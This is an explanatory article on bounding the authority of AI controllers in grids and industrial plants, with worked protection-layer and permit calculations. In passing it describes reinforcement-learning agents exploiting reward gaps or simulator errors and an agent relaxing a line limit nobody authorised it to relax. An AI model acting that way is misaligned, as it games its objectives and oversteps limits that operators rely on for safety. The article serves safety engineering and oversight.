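# When an AI controller may act without human approval in power grids and industrial plants

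## How grids and plants are controlled, and where AI enters the loop

Electricity grids, refineries, chemical works and water plants run under automatic control. Instruments measure voltages, flows, pressures and temperatures, computers compare the readings with target values, and valves, motors and circuit breakers make the corrections. Engineers call this hardware and software operational technology, to distinguish it from office computing. Researchers and companies now want to add AI to it, usually as a controller or adviser trained on data or in simulation. Older controllers follow rules written by an engineer. Whether an AI controller should act without approval for each step depends a good deal on where it sits in the control system and what stands between it and the equipment.

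### One loop

In a hypothetical tank, liquid runs in at a rate that depends on equipment upstream and runs out through a valve. The operator wants the level at a target, or setpoint, of 2.0 metres. A sensor reads 2.2 metres, so the controller calculates an error of 0.2 metres and opens the valve a little further. A second later it measures again and repeats the calculation. This is feedback control. It is called a closed loop because the controller measures, acts and uses the new measurement for its next action without a person approving each one.

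Most industrial loops size the correction with a rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. Write *e* for the measured level minus the setpoint:

valve opening = normal opening + Kp · *e* + Ki · ∫*e* dt + Kd · d*e*/dt

If Kp is 50 percentage points per metre, an error of 0.2 metres opens the valve by 10 points. If the inflow then rises permanently and the tank needs exactly those 10 extra points to pass it, the proportional term alone lets the level settle at 2.2 metres, because it holds the valve further open only while there is an error. The integral term corrects this by adding up the error over time. With Ki at 5 points per metre per minute, it opens the valve by about one more point in the first minute and keeps adjusting until the error is gone. The derivative term reacts to how fast the level is moving and damps the overshoot.

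Three numbers, called gains, describe the whole controller. Given a decent model of the tank, an engineer can calculate whether the loop will settle or oscillate. If the gains are too high and the valve is slow, it will oscillate, because each correction arrives late, overshoots, and produces an opposite correction that is also late.

### The layers of a plant

A large plant has hundreds or thousands of control loops. The bottom layer consists of field devices (sensors, valves, pumps and motors). The local controllers, mostly PID, are one layer up and repeat their calculation every second or faster.

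Control loops can interfere with each other. Adding heat at the bottom of a distillation column changes the pressure, purity and level together, but a PID controller handles only one variable. Many plants therefore add a layer called advanced process control, usually model predictive control. Every minute or so, a program uses a model of the plant to predict how the main variables will change over the next hour or more. It searches for the sequence of moves that minimises Σ(*y* − *r*)² + λ·Σ(Δ*u*)², where *y* is the predicted value, *r* the target, Δ*u* the size of each move and λ a weight that penalises large moves, while keeping *y* and *u* within fixed limits. It carries out only the first move, normally by sending new setpoints to the PID controllers, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. An operator switches the program on and can switch it off, but does not approve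 each move.

Operators handle the remaining work, which includes responding to alarms, changing setpoints, switching a loop to manual and moving the valve themselves, and managing start-ups and shutdowns. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?*, a trade-press article on offshore oil production, reports that pumps, compressors and subsurface drives must restart in a precise, interdependent order while wellhead pressures change from day to day, and that a single misstep can mean losing as much as a week of production.

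The safety instrumented system is separate from these controls, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the plant to a safe state, meaning that the hazard is absent or held at an acceptable level. On the tank, a second level sensor might close a shut-off valve on the inlet at 3.0 metres, whatever the PID controller is doing. Engineers insist on the separation so that a fault in normal control cannot also disable the safety system. They call such an independent barrier a protection layer, and they grade how reliable it must be by safety integrity level.

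### The layers of a grid

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz; when there is too much, the frequency rises. The control layers are ordered by how quickly they act.

Protection is the fastest form of control. A relay, which measures current and voltage on a line, detects a short circuit within milliseconds and signals a circuit breaker to open. On a high-voltage line, the fault is typically cleared in about a tenth of a second, too fast for a person to take part. Some operators also install remedial action schemes, prearranged responses that disconnect generators or load when a specified combination of outages occurs.

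Frequency control works over seconds. Each generator has a governor that raises output in proportion to the drop in frequency. For example, the governor on a 500-megawatt unit in a 60-hertz grid might be set to call up the unit's full capacity at a 5% drop (3 hertz). A dip of 0.06 hertz is a fiftieth of that, so the unit adds 10 megawatts. This is proportional action, and as in the tank, it doesn't remove the error. The frequency stops falling but does not return to 60. A central program, automatic generation control, supplies the integral part by sending generators revised targets every few seconds until the error is gone.

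On a timescale of minutes, economic dispatch decides how much each plant should produce. In many markets, a program recalculates this every five minutes, looking for the lowest cost at which no line overloads, and sends each generator a new target. Errors can occur even without AI. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for about 90% of the state's load. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) traces most pricing anomalies to wrong input data for the dispatch program, and adds that some of these errors could go undetected for more than six months.

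Human operators work through control-room software, mainly SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from CSDET, a centre at Idaho National Laboratory, defines SCADA as the systems for real-time monitoring and control of grid operations. Operators watch for congestion, meaning lines loaded close to their limits, and relieve it by paying generators to change output or by switching lines and substations so that power takes another route. Some of this work is manual. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, directing a switching action by telephone.

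### What changes when the controller is learned

Machines have acted on plants and grids for decades without human approval of each action. People approve the rules in advance. A protection engineer calculates the relay settings, a control engineer tunes and tests the loop, and a safety engineer checks the trip logic line by line. The rules then run automatically. Nobody writes the rule an AI controller follows, so the main question is whether anyone can approve it in the same way.

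A typical learned controller is a neural network, which computes its outputs from thousands or millions of numerical weights that training has adjusted until the outputs score well. An engineer can print the weights, but they do not translate into rules like "if the level is high, open the valve". ERCOT's staff write that this makes power-system experts hesitant to trust a network's recommendations where reliability is crucial. The main way to find out what a deep network does is to try it. Other learned models are easier to inspect. A decision tree is a chain of if-then questions that anyone can follow. The model inside advanced process control also often comes from plant data, but an engineer can look at it and confirm that opening the outlet lowers the level.

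Testing shows how a controller behaves only in the conditions tested. In the tank, the proportional term always opens the valve further as the level rises, until the valve is fully open. It may be badly tuned for a day when a second inlet pump runs, but the direction of its response is certain. A neural network whose training data never included the second pump will still produce an output, but there is no guarantee that the output will be sensible. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data hardly represent, and that there might be no way to understand its reasoning or fix the problem. RAND presents this as a risk, not as something that has happened on a grid.

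RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a working power grid and found that overall performance began to decline as they increased the number of grid operators with AI capabilities. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand these actions and respond. These are simulations from a working paper, so they should not be given too much weight, but they suggest that the grid's state can become unfamiliar because neighbouring operators changed their controllers, even when the physical equipment has not changed.

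Conditions in plants and grids also change slowly. Valves wear, feedstock varies, new solar farms connect, and a model that was accurate when engineers tested it becomes less so, which is called drift. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance describes AI in operational technology as a source of both benefit and significant risk, and gives drifting process models and the bypassing of safety processes as examples of the risk.

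People sometimes add randomness to the list. According to the article in POWER, an algorithm that gives a slightly different answer each time may suit drafting a report but does not suit a process plant. This objection is fair for language models as people usually run them, but less so for a trained control network, which engineers can run so that the same input always gives the same output. The harder worry with such a network is that two nearly identical inputs might give very different outputs.

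Reinforcement learning is one of the two kinds of AI that matter most for autonomous action. A program called an agent takes actions in an environment, nearly always a simulator at first, and receives a numerical reward or penalty after each. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. For a grid, the reward might fall with every megawatt of losses and fall steeply with every overloaded line. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it can find strategies that no engineer thought of, but it can also exploit errors in the simulator or gaps in the reward. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, an early example from 2020, describes agents that regulated voltages and reduced losses. The team installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu's power company in China, where it exchanged data with the energy management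 system every five minutes and computed an action in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence that it worked came from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, not from a record of executed commands.

In a language-model agent, a large language model produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as calls to tools, such as a power-flow simulator or a database. The software runs the tool and feeds the result back so that the model can produce the next step. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a version for transmission planners in which agents turn an engineer's request into tool calls, run the simulations and summarise the results, under human oversight. The same mechanism could also operate equipment, because a tool could be a program that sends commands to a breaker. ERCOT's staff list weaknesses that are rather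 fundamental for that use: limited training data from the power sector, missing safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles.

### Advising, setting targets, moving the actuator

An AI system can enter the layers at three places. Suppose it computes that the tank's level should be 2.3 metres. In advisory mode, it displays the number and a person decides whether to type it in. It can also write 2.3 into the PID controller as the target, and the controller then moves the valve as usual. Or it can replace the PID controller and send an opening of 63% directly to the valve.

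When the AI sets targets, the fast work is left to a controller that engineers understand. If the AI program crashes, the PID controller keeps using the last setpoint. A bad setpoint takes minutes to produce a bad tank level, which gives alarms and people some time to respond. The arrangement still isn't safe, because a PID controller will drive the tank to a bad level as accurately as to a good one. On a grid there can be much less time to respond, since the usual target is a number of megawatts and a battery can move to a new one in under a second.

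An AI that controls an actuator directly has to produce a usable output at every control interval, and a simpler controller has to be ready to take over. Few plants use AI this way. The best-known case is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, where, according to the companies involved, a reinforcement-learning controller adjusts the valves directly. On the grid, the equivalent actuator is often a breaker, which is either open or closed, so the AI cannot start with small adjustments.

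Advisory mode is usually the safe choice, but it differs little from autonomous control if recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them and the operator accepts them all. The operator's approval then adds a delay and a signature but little scrutiny.

### What grid operators use now

Transmission operators use AI for forecasting and in advisory mode, according to what they and their partners published in 2025 and 2026. ERCOT, TenneT and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) have all described their tools, and none describes a learned controller that sends setpoints to the transmission grid without human approval. An operator could be running a system it has not described publicly.

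ERCOT's white paper lists forecasting as the application already in use. The models predict how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT updates the forecasts every hour, and its staff use them to analyse the market. A second tool, for detecting price anomalies, was still in development in August 2025. The white paper also explains reinforcement learning and suggests uses for it, such as frequency control and battery operation, but does not list it among the methods for either tool.

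TenneT has brought AI further into the control room with GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours. Operators make every decision and carry out every action, and Viebahn and colleagues write that AI decision support in such control rooms is still in its infancy. The tool uses optimisation to search for a varied set of good strategies, so "AI" here covers more than trained networks. Its designers chose to show several options, with evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject, partly to reduce over-reliance. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part in the evaluation. They completed the test tasks well, some with help, and their trust score was a moderate 69 out of 100. The test included no case in which the tool offered a poor solution, which is a real gap because operators are kept in the loop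 to catch such solutions.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, places the first control-room tools, including GridOptions, in an assistance mode, where the tool advises the operator but receives no advice in return. LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation, lists topology optimisation with machine learning, which looks for better ways to switch the network, among TenneT's measures against congestion. A review of such switching tools, published by Britain's system operator, NESO, found a handful of transmission operators in early, promising stages of implementing machine learning. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, taken in 2022 and 2023. Its five use cases were forecasting, security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion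 management, and the working group, drawn largely from the power industry, framed AI as support for human operators.

CAISO, which coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States, uses language-model agents every day to help process outage requests. Power plants and line owners must ask before they take equipment out of service, and CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* introduced the work as a pilot with the software company OATI. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* now describes the system as live in production and reports that it analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so these are the vendor's figures. Some of the agents are labelled "autonomous", meaning here that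 an event can start them without a prompt. They analyse, monitor and advise, and human reviewers keep the final authority.

Research institutes are working toward AI recommendations during live operation, but the three tools described here are all advisory. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, has a tool that answers operators' questions about alarms in plain English. The tool's latest additions include "basic suggested actions" (EPRI, 2026). *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, presents eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid to give operators recommendations. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows an alarm-analysis tool from the same laboratory, with an AI model that runs on the premises.

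AI already acts by itself at the edges of the grid. RAND describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that shift consumption to cheaper hours. In its model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the building systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. RAND also says grid operators use AI to isolate faults, which would count as moving the actuator if the AI itself opens the switches.

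There is one small exception in the fastest layer. When a fault hits one of a line's three conductors, a relay can disconnect only that conductor and reconnect it a moment later, but the neighbouring live conductors may keep a weak arc burning, and reconnecting fails while the arc persists. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2023), from a working group of protection engineers, lists a neural network that detects whether the arc has gone out as an existing application, and wide-area control with reinforcement learning as an emerging one. The network gives a yes-or-no output for a single line, and engineers can test it against recordings of real arcs.

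## Deciding which decisions can be delegated

Before an AI controller acts alone, someone has to list what its connection allows it to do. At the hypothetical tank, it could raise the level setpoint by a few centimetres, start a second inlet pump, switch the PID loop to manual or silence the high-level alarm, all over the same cable. After some testing, an engineer might let the AI change the setpoint, but should never let it silence the alarm. Engineers therefore grant bounded authority, permission to act alone only on named equipment, within stated limits and under stated conditions.

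Whether a listed decision can be delegated depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, whether anyone can undo it, how long a person has to notice and step in, and how much information the decision needs. A command that is easy to reverse can still do lasting harm. An operator can, within seconds, reverse a command that re-energises a line, but cannot undo any injuries to a repair crew working on it. Information matters because a controller can use only the data it receives, and the crew's presence may be recorded only in a work permit or mentioned in a phone call.

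*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for language-model agents in energy systems, uses three similar criteria: how much information a decision needs from different layers of the system, how physically irreversible an error is, and how much time a person has to react. These criteria determine how the agent's output takes effect. In advisory closure, a person handles every output, which suits day-ahead plans and outage schedules. In approval closure, the agent works through a task over minutes to hours, and a person checks the work at intermediate points. In envelope closure, the agent acts alone within an operating envelope, the set of permitted process states and actions, and a person takes over when the process leaves it.

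Zhang and colleagues keep the agent out of protection and out of primary frequency control, which the generators' governors handle. Both functions have to behave the same way every time so that engineers can test them once, as a fixed type of equipment.

### Dispatch, voltage, load shedding and a distillation column

The table applies the four questions to four cases, two of which have to be split. The results for dispatch and voltage control come from Zhang and colleagues. The other results extend the same reasoning to decisions they do not discuss.

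| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can it be undone? | Time for a person | Information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intraday dispatch | Overloaded lines, higher cost | Partly, in the next cycle | Minutes | Outages, weather, markets | Person approves at checkpoints |
| Voltage control | Damaged or disconnected equipment | Usually, within minutes | Seconds to minutes | Mostly voltages and equipment status | AI acts alone inside an envelope |
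| Emergency load shedding | Blackout, or needless outages | Not quickly | Less than a second | Frequency | Fixed relays |
| Planned load shedding | People lose supply they depend on | Electrically yes, for customers not always | Minutes to hours | Who is connected and what they need | AI advises |
| Product quality in a distillation column | Product out of specification | Usually, by reprocessing | Minutes | Temperatures, flows, levels | AI acts alone inside an envelope |
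| Emergency shutdown of the column | Rupture and fire | No | Too little to rely on | Pressure, temperature | Safety instrumented system |

Ordinary intraday dispatch programs run without human approval, but they solve a problem that people have fixed in advance. An AI agent would also decide which problem to solve, which is a reason to require approval. Suppose two lines are out for maintenance, the wind drops, and the program finds no combination of generator outputs that keeps every line within its limit. Then a line has to run above its normal rating for twenty minutes, a factory has to be paid to cut its consumption, or some customers have to lose power. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that relaxes a limit here uses an authority nobody gave it. A later check may not catch this, because it would use the relaxed limit.

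They also reject advisory closure for this task, because an operator would have to digest every output and act on it within a fifteen-minute cycle. Their compromise is approval at checkpoints. The few prototypes they know of run on simulators, so the design is supported by reasoning but not by tests in live operation. An operator at a checkpoint might also approve too quickly.

Voltage control is easier to delegate. Operators and automatic systems adjust voltage with generator setpoints, transformer taps and banks of capacitors, and a wrong step shows up in the next measurement. The Jiangsu prototype worked on this kind of task. But the answer in the table holds only while the grid has some margin. Close to a voltage collapse, reversing the last step may not bring the voltage back, and there may be no time to try anything else. The list of delegated decisions therefore has to include the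 conditions under which the controller may take each action.

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. In an emergency, relays do it when the frequency falls below preset thresholds, and no person could approve the action in time. Fixed rules like these are fast, and people can test and approve them in advance, so the need for speed is not by itself a reason to use AI. A learned controller might shed less load on average, but a single delayed response could cause a blackout.

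When a shortage is hours away, a person has time to decide, but choosing whom to disconnect is difficult. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) points out that sorting customers into critical and flexible loads is a social choice as well as a technical one. An AI trained on past operation can reproduce old priorities after needs have changed. It could usefully calculate how many megawatts each option would save, but people who can be held accountable for the order of priority should set it.

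Some decisions about a machine can be suitable for delegation while others are not. In a distillation column, an error in product quality costs money, but there is normally time to correct it. Too much heat at the bottom of the column can raise the pressure until something breaks. The same controller handles both quality and heat, so quality decisions can be delegated safely only if other equipment limits the pressure.

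### How a learned controller can cause harm

After sorting has identified the candidates for delegation, analysts use hazard analysis to work out how each one could lead to an accident. Gazos and colleagues draw on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process, and accidents become more likely when that model doesn't match the real process. They apply this and other safety theories to microgrids, local grids that can disconnect from the main one. They did a desk study of published designs because AI in microgrids was still mostly at the research stage.

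An analyst can ask what happens if each command is wrong, late or missing, or if it is right for a measurement that is false. In the tank, a wrong command might be a setpoint of 2.9 metres, just below the 3.0-metre trip, because the reward in training favoured a full tank and did not penalise the lack of margin. On a grid, it might be a dispatch based on a load forecast that is too low. Gazos and colleagues warn that false confidence in such a forecast can bring down an entire network.

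A late action can do as much damage as a wrong one. If the inflow surges and the controller opens the outlet a minute late, the opening may be right for the earlier level but wrong for the current one. More capable models can add to the delay. In their analysis of fault detection, Gazos and colleagues found that models that distinguish more types of fault also take longer to run, while a small grid has little inertia and needs a quick response. They suggest adding simpler and faster local devices, though this makes the system more complicated.

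A missing action is often harmless, because the PID controller holds the last setpoint. But if the AI program crashes during a start-up, when the setpoint should be changing every few minutes, the last value may soon be dangerous. So the analyst has to work out what would happen if each output froze during each phase of operation.

Better training helps least when the measurement is false. Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 1.8 metres while the level is really 2.8 metres. The controller closes the outlet, which is the correct response to 1.8 metres, and the tank overfills. A PID controller would do the same. A second measurement from a different sensor helps, as does comparing the reading with the inflow and outflow.

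An analyst can seldom list every wrong action a large neural network could take. Gazos and colleagues add that such networks often do not detect when a system is in a state they cannot handle, so the output alone does not reveal the problem. Retraining on new data can also make a network lose what it learned before, so engineers have to repeat at least part of the analysis each time.

A practical approach is to assume that the controller can issue any command its interface accepts, at the worst possible moment, and to work out how the rest of the plant would respond. The analyst then does not need to know why the controller might issue a given command. This pessimistic assumption will rule out some controllers that would have worked well for years, but the analysis also shows which commands the interface should refuse.

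AI modules can also fail together. In the microgrid designs that Gazos and colleagues studied, energy management depends on forecasts and fault detection. Researchers had proposed AI for each of these three functions, usually without considering what happens when all three use it. A wrong forecast may cause every module that relies on it to make a mistake at the same moment, which analyzing one module at a time will not reveal.

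### Safety integrity levels and the rule of independence

If the controller sends a harmful command, another safeguard has to stop it, and engineers need to know how reliable that safeguard is. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related control equipment, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. The standards use four safety integrity levels (SILs) and two measures of failure. The measure is the probability of failing when needed for a function that acts only rarely, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts frequently or continuously. HSE, the British safety regulator, sets the dividing line at one demand a year.

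| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

A level applies to a complete function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, so a highly reliable computer does not help much if the valve it controls sticks one time in twenty.

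The table does not cover ordinary control systems. For a system that is not safety-related, HSE's guidance allows no claim better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. SIL 1 starts at the same figure, so a company cannot claim a safety-grade failure rate for equipment that was not built to the safety standard. An AI controller that optimises production is part of normal control, so the limit should apply to it however well it performed in simulation.

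Normal control can also serve as a protection layer, but IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for it. The figure "shall be less than or equal to 10", according to the clause that Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a longtime contributor to the American committee on the standard, reads out in a podcast recorded in January 2025. An engineer must therefore assume that the layer fails at least one time in ten when it is needed.

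Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame, and it can also sound an alarm so that an operator acts. The plant may count both responses as layers of protection if a failed pump stopped the flow, but only one if the control system itself did. An AI that writes setpoints into the control system would most naturally count as part of it, so if a harmful setpoint caused the problem, the plant could count only one layer.

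A sample calculation from the equipment maker ABB estimates how often a distillation column would rupture and burn without a safety instrumented system. When a loss of cooling water starts the accident, the estimate is 1 in 10 million per year. When a failure of the steam control loop starts it, the estimate rises to 1 in a million per year, because the loop cannot protect the column against its own failure and its tenfold reduction in risk no longer counts.

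Marszal reads out a requirement that each layer in the control system "shall be independent and separate from the initiating source and from each other". It applies only as far as the claimed risk reduction requires, so some sharing is possible. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since replaced, mentions sensors and valves as equipment that plants often consider sharing between normal control and safety, if it fails rarely enough. Marszal is stricter about two layers in one control system, allowing them to share the processor but requiring separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices. With that separation, his fault-tree calculations support a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but not 1,000.

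A backup controller that waits to take over from the main one does not count as an independent layer, because the two share parts and the backup never starts if the main controller's fault goes undetected. A second copy of the same neural network would be no better, because it would make the same mistake on the same data. Even a different AI model may be a weak check. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about hospitals, where a second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots, and it also applies to plants.

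Companies might also want to put AI inside the safety function. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 ruled this out for programmable safety controllers that a plant chose for SIL 2 based on their past use. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, posted by BSI, the British standards body, would cover some classes of AI software, with additional requirements for one class. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, the new edition is due in early 2027. The second edition remains current until then.

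### A protection-layer calculation

The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. An AI controller issues one harmful command a year, which would burst a vessel if nothing stopped it. An operator checks every command before it goes out and misses 1 harmful command in 10. Behind the operator are an interlock that closes the feed valve and a relief valve that releases pressure, and each fails 1 time in 100. An accident requires all three to fail:

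1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

This is one accident in 100,000 years. If the company removes the operator's check so that the AI can act alone, the calculation becomes:

1 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

Accidents are now ten times as frequent, although the AI performs as well as before. If the company's target was one accident in 100,000 years, another layer of protection must cut the accident rate by a factor of ten.

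The operator's figure is realistic. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action about 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 1 in 100. An operator who approves hundreds of AI commands a day, nearly all of them fine, could easily do worse than 1 in 10. In that case, removing the check raises the risk less than tenfold, but only because the risk was already higher than the company thought.

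The obvious replacement is a run-time check, a separate mechanism that tests each proposed action and passes, changes or blocks it. Inside the normal control system, it can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, and only if it has its own measurements. That is just enough here. The check still needs maintenance and testing. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* sets out for inspectors how plants should manage functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. The company could also improve the interlock until it fails only 1 time in 1,000.

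A third option is to improve the AI itself so that it issues a harmful command only once in ten years. This is barely within HSE's limit of one failure in 11 years for ordinary control, and it is hard to prove. If harmful commands occur at random at a steady rate, and a controller runs for *T* years without one, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* per year. Showing a rate of one in ten years therefore takes 30 years of operation without a harmful command. Thirty identical plants could collect that experience in one year if their conditions were similar and nobody retrained the controller during that year.

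The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the next no more likely. A shared sensor breaks this assumption. Suppose that a tenth of the harmful commands, one every ten years, come from a false pressure reading, and that the operator's screen and the interlock both use the same sensor. Neither will stop the command, and only the relief valve remains:

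1/10 per year × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

These commands alone cause an accident every 1,000 years, a hundred times as often as first calculated. Separate sensors remove this fault, but the process can still disable several layers of protection at once. Marszal mentions that material that plugs a relief valve may also plug the safety system's sensors.

The number of harmful commands also depends on how often the AI acts. If one command in a million is harmful, a controller that acts every minute issues one about every two years. A controller that acts every second issues about 32 a year. At that rate, the interlock no longer counts as a function that acts only rarely, so the engineer has to use the failure rates per hour instead of the simple multiplication. A company that speeds up an AI controller should therefore redo the calculation, even if the model has not changed.

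The calculation is harder on a grid, because the consequences of a wrong setpoint for one battery depend on what every other generator and battery is doing. If a thousand batteries run the same controller, they may all get the same wrong setpoint at once, and reserves that would have covered one battery's error will not be enough.

### The dispute over full autonomy

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at RTE, the French transmission operator, argued that a fully autonomous grid "falls short" for such a large and critical system, even if it might be tempting as operation becomes more complex. Operating a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, which they thought only people could reasonably provide at the time. They compared deep learning to human intuition, which is fast and usually right in familiar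 situations, and left the slower reasoning about unfamiliar ones to the operator.

Marot and colleagues also worried that operators would lose their skills. Today's operators know their part of the network in detail. If they come to rely on a persuasive system, that knowledge fades, and the consequences could be catastrophic when the system fails. This concern applies to a good adviser almost as much as to an autonomous controller, and Marot and colleagues wanted regular training and manual problem-solving in either case. They still accepted that some tasks could eventually be automated.

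The position had changed little by 2025. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that AI should enhance human decision-making, not replace it. Marot is a co-author, as are researchers from TenneT and from the railway and aviation fields. Their framework allows a mix of manual and autonomous actions and adds continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour. CISA and its partner agencies also advise limiting how much AI controls without a human involved.

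Dai and colleagues, who work in operations research, think autonomy can go further if it comes with more structure. Their possible uses on power grids include automated dispatch, reserve management and remedial actions at machine speed. They would expand an AI's authority only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person who takes over when the response is not enough. They also consider current generative AI unreliable as an autonomous operator in safety-critical settings. Like the RTE paper, theirs is a conceptual argument, and it reports no grid trial.

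Zhang and colleagues argue that renewable generation forces operators to reschedule more often, and that the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow at the same pace. Marot and colleagues describe the same overload but propose a better assistant, whereas Zhang and colleagues want agents to take over the whole cycle of work, with people controlling it at the points described above. They say the work cannot be delegated in pieces, because an agent that cannot gather its own data, run the tools or carry out the plan leaves the laborious parts to people. This seems too strong, since CAISO's outage agents appear to save a good deal of work even though they only analyse and advise. The figures for those savings come from the vendor, however.

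Much of the disagreement is about what accountability requires. If a person has to approve each action, no fast controller can qualify. But grids have never required this. The engineer who calculated a protection relay's settings is accountable when it trips. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agents, in which people authorise a goal and an envelope instead of each action. This works for an AI controller if someone can state the envelope precisely and a separate mechanism enforces it, but it works less well where the right action depends on circumstances that nobody wrote down.

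So the accountability argument does not rule out narrow delegation. Operators' loss of skill is harder to answer, because it gets worse the longer the controller works well and makes them less able to take over. Delegation looks defensible for voltage control on a grid with some margin, or for product quality in a column with working safety systems. For dispatch during a shortage, the RTE researchers still have the stronger argument, because the difficult part is deciding which limit to relax or which customer's supply to cut.

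## Setting the limits of the controller's authority

Anyone who lets an AI controller manage grid voltage, or product quality in a distillation column, has to write down exactly what it may do. An instruction such as "keep the line safe" leaves the controller to decide what "safe" means. The permission has to be written as numbers and conditions that a separate mechanism can check each command against before the command reaches the equipment.

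The table shows what a permit for one 100 MW grid battery could contain. It is an illustration, and the figures are invented.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The power setpoint of this battery and nothing else | Commands to breakers or alarms over the same connection |
| Value range | 0 to 100 MW of discharge | Setpoints the battery cannot or should not reach |
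| Rate of change | 4 MW per minute | Swings too fast for other plants to follow |
| Cumulative limit | 120 MW of total movement per hour, 200 MWh of discharge per day | Constant small moves, or an empty battery by evening |
| Process state | All lines in the area in service | Use of limits that engineers calculated for a different network |
| Data quality | A line reading less than 10 seconds old, with no fault flag | Action on old or doubtful measurements |
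| Expiry | 5 minutes for each setpoint, 90 days for the permit | A forgotten setpoint or an outdated permit |

The cumulative limit is easy to overlook, but without it a controller could raise the battery's output by 20 MW in one five-minute interval and lower it by 20 MW in the next, all day, while staying within the range and the rate limit. That adds up to 240 MW of movement an hour, which wears out the battery and does little for the grid. The limit in the table would stop this after half an hour.

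Each setpoint expires after five minutes, and the battery then moves to a default output. Without this limit, if the AI program crashed, the battery would hold its last setpoint while conditions on the line changed. The whole permit expires after 90 days because the grid around the battery changes, and an engineer should have to review the figures again.

The limits also have to hold throughout a sequence of commands. Suppose the AI shifts 30 MW of output from one battery to another that affects the same line equally. The line's flow is the same before and after the shift, but if the second battery's output rises before the first's falls, the line carries extra power for several minutes. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of fault among the failure modes of AI agents, and they would authorise the whole path instead of only the end point.

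### A battery near a loaded line

The next example is also an illustration. A line is rated at 400 MW, and the operator keeps a margin of 5%, so it may carry 380 MW. It now carries 360 MW. The battery from the table is discharging at 40 MW, and each extra megawatt from it adds 0.6 MW to this line, while the rest takes other routes. The AI may therefore add

(380 − 360) / 0.6 = 33 MW

If the meter can be wrong by 5 MW, the true flow may be 365 MW, and the permitted increase falls to

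(380 − 365) / 0.6 = 25 MW

The battery's range would allow another 60 MW. The rate limit of 4 MW per minute allows 20 MW before the next calculation in five minutes. The AI may add only the smallest of these amounts, which is 20 MW. That raises the line's flow by 12 MW to 372 MW. In the next interval, the rate limit again allows 20 MW, but the line limit allows only (380 − 377) / 0.6 = 5 MW, so the AI may add only 5 MW.

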